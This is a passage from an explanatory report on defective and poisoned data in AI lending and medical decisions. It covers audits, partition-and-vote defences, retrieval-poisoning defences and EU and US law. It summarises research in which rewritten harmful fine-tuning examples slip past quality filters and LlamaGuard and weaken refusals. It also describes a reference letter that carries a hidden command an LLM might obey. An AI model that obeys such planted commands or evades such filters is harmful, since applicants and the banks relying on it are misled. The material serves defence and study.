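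A label audit compares a sample of labels with independent evidence, such as the bank's payment ledger. Its success depends on where the auditors look. Suppose 40 of 100,000 loan records are invented, and the ledger is sound. A random sample of 1,000 has only about a one in three chance of including an invented loan:

1 − (1 − 0.0004)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

If all forty are in a group of sixty loans, checking five loans from that group has a 99.7 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Auditors should therefore start with the groups whose scores changed most since the previous model. Even a perfect audit of the labels misses clean-label poisoning, because every label is correct.

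### Why filtering for quality is not filtering for truth

Developers of LLMs often score training text on features such as clear writing, completeness and educational value, and keep only the highest-scoring text. A well-written article can score highly on all of these even if it gets one number wrong and recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug.

A theorem in Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, makes this precise. Suppose an attacker alters genuine texts without changing any text's quality score Q by more than δ, and the filter keeps texts that score at least τ. Then:

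share of altered texts kept ≥ share of genuine texts with Q ≥ τ + δ

If changing a dose in an article leaves its score the same, the filter keeps at least as large a share of the false articles as of the true ones. A stricter threshold removes more true articles as well as more false ones.

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker designs examples to pass the filter. They added 100 planted examples to 1,900 clean ones, filtered the mixture by quality and used the remainder to fine-tune open LLMs. Some planted examples were openly harmful. Software had rewritten other harmful examples to score well while still weakening the model's refusals. The table shows how many of each 100 passed the filter for one model, Llama2-7B-Chat.

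| Share of all examples removed | Openly harmful examples kept | Rewritten examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 100 |
| 30% | 6 | 100 |
| 50% | 6 | 100 |
| 70% | 6 | 91 |
| 90% | 0 | 91 |

The strictest filter left about 200 examples, 91 of them planted, raising the planted share from 5 to about 45 per cent. The researchers then gave the models 330 harmful requests, and another LLM rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The strictest filtering raised the poisoned model's average score from 2.55 to 3.30, but lowered the average for a model fine-tuned only on clean examples from 2.25 to 1.65.

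A separate safety filter, LlamaGuard, flagged 87 of the 100 openly harmful examples but only 7 of the rewritten ones. The rewritten examples also passed filtering by two other quality scorers more often than ordinary poisoned examples did, although the attack used only one scorer to prepare them.

The main experiments used fairly old models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and measured whether the models complied with harmful requests, not whether they gave false advice. The attacker controlled one in twenty of the fine-tuning examples before filtering. The findings are good evidence that a quality filter can fail against an attacker who prepares for it, but they don't show how often false medical or financial claims get past such a filter.

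The NSA also suggests adding clean examples until they outnumber the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues' backdoors and the forty invented loans suggest that this helps only if the clean examples are about the same subject as the poisoned ones.

### Splitting the records among models that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that works without identifying bad records. It splits the training records among many separate models, and a hash of each record determines which model receives it. The models then vote on each new case, and the most popular answer wins. Adding or removing one record affects only one model, so it can change only one vote.

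If the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the number of added or removed records that cannot change the result is

ρ = ⌊(a − b) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. (The full formula also allows for ties.) Suppose 101 models vote 70 to 31 to refuse a loan. Half of the 39-vote margin, rounded down, is 19. Even if 19 planted records each switched a vote, the result would still be 51 to 50 for refusal. An altered record counts twice, as one removal and one addition, so the guarantee covers only nine alterations.

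This protection reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this loss of accuracy on standard image datasets.

| Images | Number of models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated for half of the test images | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
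| Animals and vehicles | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Animals and vehicles | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Animals and vehicles | 1,000 | 44.5% | – | 5.0 hours |

The times are for training the models in turn on one processor. Using several processors would be quicker, but every model must still answer each new case. For animals and vehicles, using more models gave less protection because the models became too inaccurate for their answers to match. With 1,000 models, most answers were wrong even without an attack.

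A variant that defends only against changed labels loses much less accuracy. Each model can be trained on all the images but only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models, accuracy on images of animals and vehicles was 89.0 per cent, and the classifications of half the test images could withstand 392 changed labels. This variant would suit a bank that trusts its loan records but fears that someone has relabelled the defaults.

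The guarantee covers only 19 records, and the broker invented forty loans. If their hashes spread them at random, they would reach about 33 of the 101 models, about 23 of which would otherwise have voted to refuse the loan. The loan would be approved if 20 of those 23 switched their votes. The attack could still fail, because one invented loan may not change a model's vote, but the bank could no longer rule out its success. A guarantee against forty records requires a vote of at least 91 to 10.

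Small groups are again the hardest to protect. If a group has only 20 genuine loans, about 83 of the 101 models receive none, so an invented loan may be a model's only example from that group. A much stronger general guarantee may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition and vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the paper's conjecture is true.

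### Checks when an application arrives

The bank's software can check the carpenter's application before an LLM reads it. For example, it can make "other debts" a required field and reject a form that leaves it empty. But an applicant who doesn't know the answer may type zero to get past the check, which turns missing data into false data. The form should therefore offer "none" and "don't know" as separate answers, and the software should store them separately.

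A range check rejects a monthly income of minus 400 euros but accepts 400, which some applicants do earn. If 4,000 was mistyped as 400, a consistency check can detect the error by comparing the entry with monthly deposits of 4,000. It won't detect a forger who changes both the declared income and the bank statement to match.

Freshness checks compare a record's age with how quickly its contents become outdated. A credit report from six months ago can't show a loan from last month. The software needs the date of each entry, not just the date of the report, because a report the bureau issues today may contain entries that a lender last updated months ago.

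Restricting the system to approved sources can stop many forgeries. If the carpenter's bank statement comes straight from the bank, a forged copy in the document store has no effect. Approved sources still make mistakes, such as a credit bureau that merges two people's files, so important facts need corroboration.

Two sources corroborate each other only if one did not copy the other. Suppose each source is wrong with probability e, and the second copies the first with probability c. The chance that both give the same wrong answer is at most

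e × [c + (1 − c)e]

If two sources each have errors in 5 per cent of their entries and the errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25 per cent of entries. If the second source copies half of its entries from the first, both will be wrong on 2.6 per cent, about ten times as many.

The software should keep documents separate from the bank's instructions to guard against prompt injection, as with résumés. Since an LLM may still follow a hidden command, the bank should also limit what the assistant can do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with CISA, the NSA and others, advises against giving AI agents broad access. It also warns about systems that check permissions only at start-up instead of before each action. An assistant that reads reference letters should not be able to change loan records. This limits the damage, but a hidden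 command could still make the assistant's recommendation more favourable. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which presumably excludes deciding who gets a loan.

The last check before a recommendation is whether a missing fact could change it. LLMs often guess missing facts, so ordinary software should make this check. For the carpenter's van loan, undisclosed debt payments above 400 euros a month would change the decision, so the software can withhold the recommendation until someone has checked his debts. This is harder in medicine, where someone must first specify which missing facts could change the recommendation for each kind of case.

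### Do defences for retrieval work?

Many defences against retrieval poisoning look for signs that several passages come from one attacker. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a system that retrieves extra passages, removes duplicates, groups the rest by meaning and discards groups that look coordinated. The system made poisoning less successful in tests with six LLMs and three sets of questions. It works less well when the search returns only a few planted passages, and it may discard honest sources that agree. For example, genuine complaints from four customers who had the same experience with a valuation firm may look as coordinated as four planted reviews praising it.

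Voting can also protect retrieval. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes an earlier system, RobustRAG, that answers from each passage separately and then combines the answers. This helps when planted passages are a minority, but it can't be expected to when four of the five are planted, as in the valuation firm example.

The type of search also affects whether planted texts work. In *RAGuard* (2026), they exploited search by meaning but had almost no effect on keyword search, even without a defence. The attack on keyword search never succeeded when 5 to 20 per cent of the collection was poisoned, and succeeded 1.1 per cent of the time at 30 per cent. The researchers had not yet tested their system against the PoisonedRAG attack. But a false review that names the valuation firm and uses the same words as the loan officer's question would probably rank high in keyword search.

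The most useful tests let the attacker adapt to the defence. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes two such tests of a filter that looks for unnatural text. In one, GPT-4 paraphrased the planted passages, and in the other, people rewrote them by hand to look genuine. Li and colleagues' rewritten training examples show how much such adaptation can matter.

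*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports that defences against poisoning have consistently shown substantial vulnerabilities in recent benchmarks. *SilentRetrieval* cites one comparison of 13 attacks and seven defences in which attacks were less effective on larger document collections, though collection size may not help with subjects that have little genuine material.

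### Finding errors after the decision

Over time, loan applicants may come to differ from the people in the training records. This is called data drift, and it makes a model less accurate. The NSA advises organisations to monitor a system's inputs and outputs, and suggests that slow changes are probably drift and abrupt ones probably come from an attack.

The speed of a change in the data is a weak guide to intent. The NSA's examples of drift include a supplier switching from miles to kilometres, which is abrupt but innocent. A broker who adds two false loans a month changes the data slowly. Both kinds of change deserve investigation, and figures for each group and each source are more likely than an overall average to reveal the broker's false loans.

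A bank can also keep a set of test cases with known answers and run them through every new version of its model. If poisoning changes the answers for a share q of cases, the chance that N random tests all miss it is (1 − q)ᴺ. If the affected group makes up 0.02 per cent of cases, 500 random tests will miss the change about 90 per cent of the time. Including a few test cases from every small group would be a better use of the same effort, though even these would probably miss a backdoor.

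Appeals give the bank information that its own tests lack, because applicants know facts about themselves that are missing from the records. If three successful appeals involve the same credit bureau, the bank should check other decisions that relied on that bureau's data. However, appeals mostly reveal wrongful refusals, because applicants have little reason to challenge a wrongful approval. The bank also has to correct every copy of an error, including those in the assistant's stored memory and the next set of training records.

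To find and reverse other decisions based on the same error, the bank needs to keep the model version, the records used and their dates for each decision. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems' components and to make sure suppliers report incidents when they discover them. If a credit bureau reports that it merged files throughout March, the bank can then find every decision that used one of those files, correct the data and run the model again. It should first contact the people whose results change.

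Bad training data are harder to correct, because the bank must retrain the model and reassess past applicants. With partition and vote, it would retrain only the models that received bad records. Neither remedy can restore a business opportunity that an applicant lost while waiting.

### One loan file, eight faults

Suppose the carpenter's application contains or relies on all the faults in this table.

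| Fault | Check most likely to stop it | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| An employee relabelled old defaults as repaid | Signed changes and an audit against the payment ledger | Someone also falsified the ledger |
| A clerk typed 400 euros instead of 4,000 | Comparison of income with deposits | The deposits are missing too |
| A forged bank statement is in the document store | Statement direct from the bank | An accomplice at the bank supplies it |
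| The credit report is older than his latest car loan | Freshness check on each entry | The lender has not reported the loan yet |
| "Other debts" is empty | Required field, then abstention | He guesses zero |
| A reference letter contains a hidden command | Separation and limited permissions | The LLM obeys it when writing its recommendation |
| Planted reviews praise the valuation firm | A valuation from an independent firm | The second firm copies the first one's figure |
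| He owes money to a former business partner and writes "none" | No check | – |

The carpenter's former business partner does not report to a credit bureau, and the carpenter repays him 500 euros a month from cash earnings that he never deposits. The carpenter's declared income, bank statements and credit report all agree. The van loan would leave him with 100 euros a month, half the reserve the bank requires, but the software calculates 600 because it omits the debt. The bank may find out about the debt only when he misses a payment, and even then it may record an ordinary default.

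## What does the law require, and who answers for the harm?

No check would have found the carpenter's debt to his former partner, and only the carpenter was at fault. Someone has a legal duty to prevent or correct most other defects in the data. Suppose the carpenter applies for a loan again, this time as a private customer, and a credit bureau puts the bankruptcy of another man with the same name in his file. A vendor's model retrieves the file and recommends refusing the loan, and the bank's loan officer agrees.

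In the EU, his position depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, and the AI Act, whose duties for lending software start in December 2027. The US has no comparable federal law on AI, so there he would rely on older credit laws and newer state laws.

### Which uses the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act's main duties for decision-support systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. *Annex III*, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the high-risk uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the current dates for these duties.

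| Field | High-risk uses | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Assessing a person's creditworthiness; assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| Law and public agencies | Helping a court research or apply the law; deciding on public benefits; some police assessments of people and evidence | 2 December 2027 |
| Employment | Filtering and evaluating applicants; decisions on promotion and dismissal; monitoring staff | 2 December 2027 |
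| Health care | Emergency triage; deciding who is eligible for public health services | 2 December 2027 |
| Health care | Software that counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment before sale | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's high-risk list includes research software made for judges, but not similar tools used by law firms. It also leaves out agents that trade shares. Software that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category, but William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* points out that the category for life and health insurance has no such exemption. Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act altogether, because a recital excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

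The Omnibus postponed the two dates from August 2026 and August 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore install a lending model in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting those duties. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new loans would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

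### Accurate and sufficient data

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a model. Besides the quality standard described earlier, the European Commission's text requires developers to consider where the data came from, what they are supposed to measure, and which gaps in them prevent compliance. A developer who used the cost of care as a proxy for need would have to examine whether cost reflects need.

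None of this covers the carpenter's file, because the model retrieves it only when he applies. The file is input data, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. Article 26 does not mention accuracy. The bank could argue that bankruptcy records are relevant to lending and that the bureau controls this record.

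The GDPR fills much of this gap. Article 5 requires organisations that control personal data to keep that data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase any that is false. This duty applies to both the bureau's file and the bank's own copy.

In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". An error doesn't break this rule if the procedures were reasonable. A vendor has the same duty only if it assembles or evaluates information about people to sell reports on them. The plaintiffs in the Eightfold case say that company does this. A vendor whose software only reads the bureau's file probably doesn't have this duty.

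Leaving data out is often legal. US lenders generally report to credit bureaus voluntarily, so a lender that never reports the carpenter's car loan breaks no rule, even though the gap misleads the next lender.

### Protection against tampering

The European Commission's *Article 15* expressly names data poisoning, which it describes as manipulation of the training data set. Developers of high-risk systems must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to it. The same applies to poisoned components and to inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

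A forged document in a retrieval collection could count as an input designed to cause a mistake, though it isn't training data. Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its outputs. These provisions probably cover retrieval poisoning, though no court has tested them. For honest mistakes, such as the bureau's, the developer must make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies.

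US health privacy rules require hospitals and insurers to protect electronic health information from improper alteration or destruction, whether or not an AI system uses it.

### Human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. The design must enable reviewers to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and override the system's output. Under Article 26, the bank must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case.

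Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility between developers and deployers asymmetric. Article 14 makes the developer responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the bank, as deployer, decides how many files an officer handles in an hour. Awareness may not be enough, since flawed advice misled even physicians trained in AI.

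GDPR Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected the credit bureaus' argument that they only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. So if the bureau also gives the bank a score, and the officer nearly always follows it, the carpenter may have Article 22 rights against the bureau.

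According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. The law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the employer can't use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

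The law's effect depends on what the reviewer consults. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software flags an employee as chronically absent, but the personnel file shows protected leave. However, a reviewer may also corroborate an output with the information underlying it. A supervisor could check a warehouse worker's low score against the same scanner log, which would show a ten-minute pause but not the broken conveyor belt. SB 947 does not cover hiring, although a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 did. The two articles give different dates for when SB 947 takes effect, 1 July 2027 in the first and 1 January in the second.

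Newsom signed rules for professionals the same day. AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from replacing a licensed professional's judgment with AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that lawyers may not hand core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI.

Some medical software, by contrast, is regulated less because a doctor can review its recommendations. A 2016 law exempts certain decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. One condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, as Cooley's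 *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

On 6 January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. The agency will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A doctor who can review the software's reasoning may still not notice that it retrieved another patient's blood test.

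### A safeguard, or someone to blame?

Supporters of mandatory review argue that a person can notice what software misses and stop a decision before it does harm. The officer could phone the carpenter and learn in a minute that he has never been bankrupt. Michigan's unemployment agency is an example of what can happen without human review. The California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* presents SB 947's requirement for human oversight as a way to prevent abuses. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

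Critics reply that a reviewer may take the blame despite having little control. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people often cannot do what those policies require. He also argued that nominal oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. Courts already hold lawyers responsible for false citations, even those that come from a product sold to lawyers.

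An organisation may also reduce its legal duties by adding a reviewer who catches very little, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automation and the FDA exemption depends partly on a doctor's ability to review the advice. California's privacy regulator has tried to prevent this in rules that businesses must follow from January 2027. A decision counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Much of the customer data that banks hold falls outside these rules, because the state's privacy law exempts data governed by federal financial privacy law.

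The critics' case is stronger against laws that require only a reviewer's presence than against review by someone with independent evidence and enough time to use it. Regulators could distinguish the two by measuring how well reviewers perform. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist would confirm that the loan officer had taken a course, while testing the officer with planted files would give an estimate of how many forged statements the officer misses. If the bank had to publish that estimate, it would be harder to blame one officer for a failure the bank had expected.

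### Reasons for the person affected

A refused applicant needs to know which fact counted against him before he can show it is false. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a system listed in Annex III significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge erroneous decisions without this information.

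It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus did not postpone it, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore add little to the GDPR.

The Court of Justice strengthened the GDPR right in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used the personal data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or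 court, which decides what to disclose. For the carpenter, a useful explanation would be that the application would have succeeded without the bankruptcy.

US lenders generally have 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant their decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons. A statement that he failed to reach the required score isn't enough. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau and tell him he can get a free copy of the report. An applicant who has never been bankrupt will know something is wrong if the reasons include bankruptcy.

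False information from another source, such as a web page, is harder to trace. The lender has to disclose only the nature of that information, and only if the applicant asks in writing.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, including ones on background checks and algorithmic scores for hiring. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation, but the underlying duties remain because they come from statutes and binding regulations.

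### Correction and appeal

Under the GDPR, the carpenter can require the bureau to correct his file, and the bureau must normally respond within a month. It must also tell organisations that received the false entry about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. From 20 November 2026, EU consumer credit rules will also let an applicant ask a lender to have a person review an automated assessment and the resulting decision.

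A US bureau generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute and must correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. But the bankruptcy is real, so a clerk who checks only whether the court record exists will confirm it. Even if the bureau corrects the file, federal credit-reporting law doesn't require the bank to reconsider the loan.

Colorado will go further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the state replaced its 2024 AI law in May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it. It covers fields including employment, lending, insurance and health care, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the US privacy group EPIC, says people will be able to correct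 inaccurate data and, in some cases, obtain human review. But many industries are exempt, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

### Who pays?

The duties in the carpenter's case fall on three organisations. The loan officer owes him nothing directly under these laws.

| Party | Main duties in the EU | Main duties in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | Keep data accurate, correct errors and inform recipients | Follow reasonable procedures and investigate disputes |
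| Vendor | From December 2027, use suitable training data and build a secure system that people can oversee | Few federal duties unless it sells reports on people |
| Bank | Correct its own data and explain the decision; from December 2027, use relevant inputs and competent reviewers | Give specific reasons and name the bureau |
| Loan officer | Answers to the bank | Answers to the bank |

Doctors and lawyers have professional duties of their own. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a court can punish a lawyer, even if a vendor's system supplied the false information.

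Under the AI Act, breaches of these duties can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies. None of that money goes to the person harmed. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove that an AI system caused damage, but withdrew it in 2025.

Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026, a patient injured by defective software can seek compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The rules cover injury and property damage, but not the lost income of someone refused a loan or a job.

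The carpenter could instead claim compensation under the GDPR. He would have to prove that a breach caused his loss, but the bureau or bank would then have to prove that it was not responsible. In the US, he would generally have to prove that the bureau's procedures were unreasonable, although he can't see how it matches names to files. He could receive between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving the size of his loss, but he would have to prove actual damage if the violation was careless.

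US courts also require a concrete injury. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after a TransUnion report flagged him as a possible match for someone on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez brought a class action on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could claim damages for the false alerts.

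The bank and vendor may have agreed in advance who bears the cost of a claim. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Colorado's new law voids clauses that protect a party from the cost of its own discriminatory use of automated systems. Using a mistaken bankruptcy record isn't necessarily discriminatory, so any such clause in this bank's contract might still be enforceable.

To recover the value of the lost loan, the carpenter would also have to show that the bank would have approved it without the bankruptcy. The evidence is in the bank's records of the decision, which the bank may not keep for long. Article 26 requires most deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, although banks must follow financial record-keeping rules. Since October 2025, employers in California have had to keep data from automated employment decisions for four years. An applicant who discovers a year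 later that an employer confused him with someone else may therefore still find the evidence in California, but it may be gone in an EU country that requires only six months.
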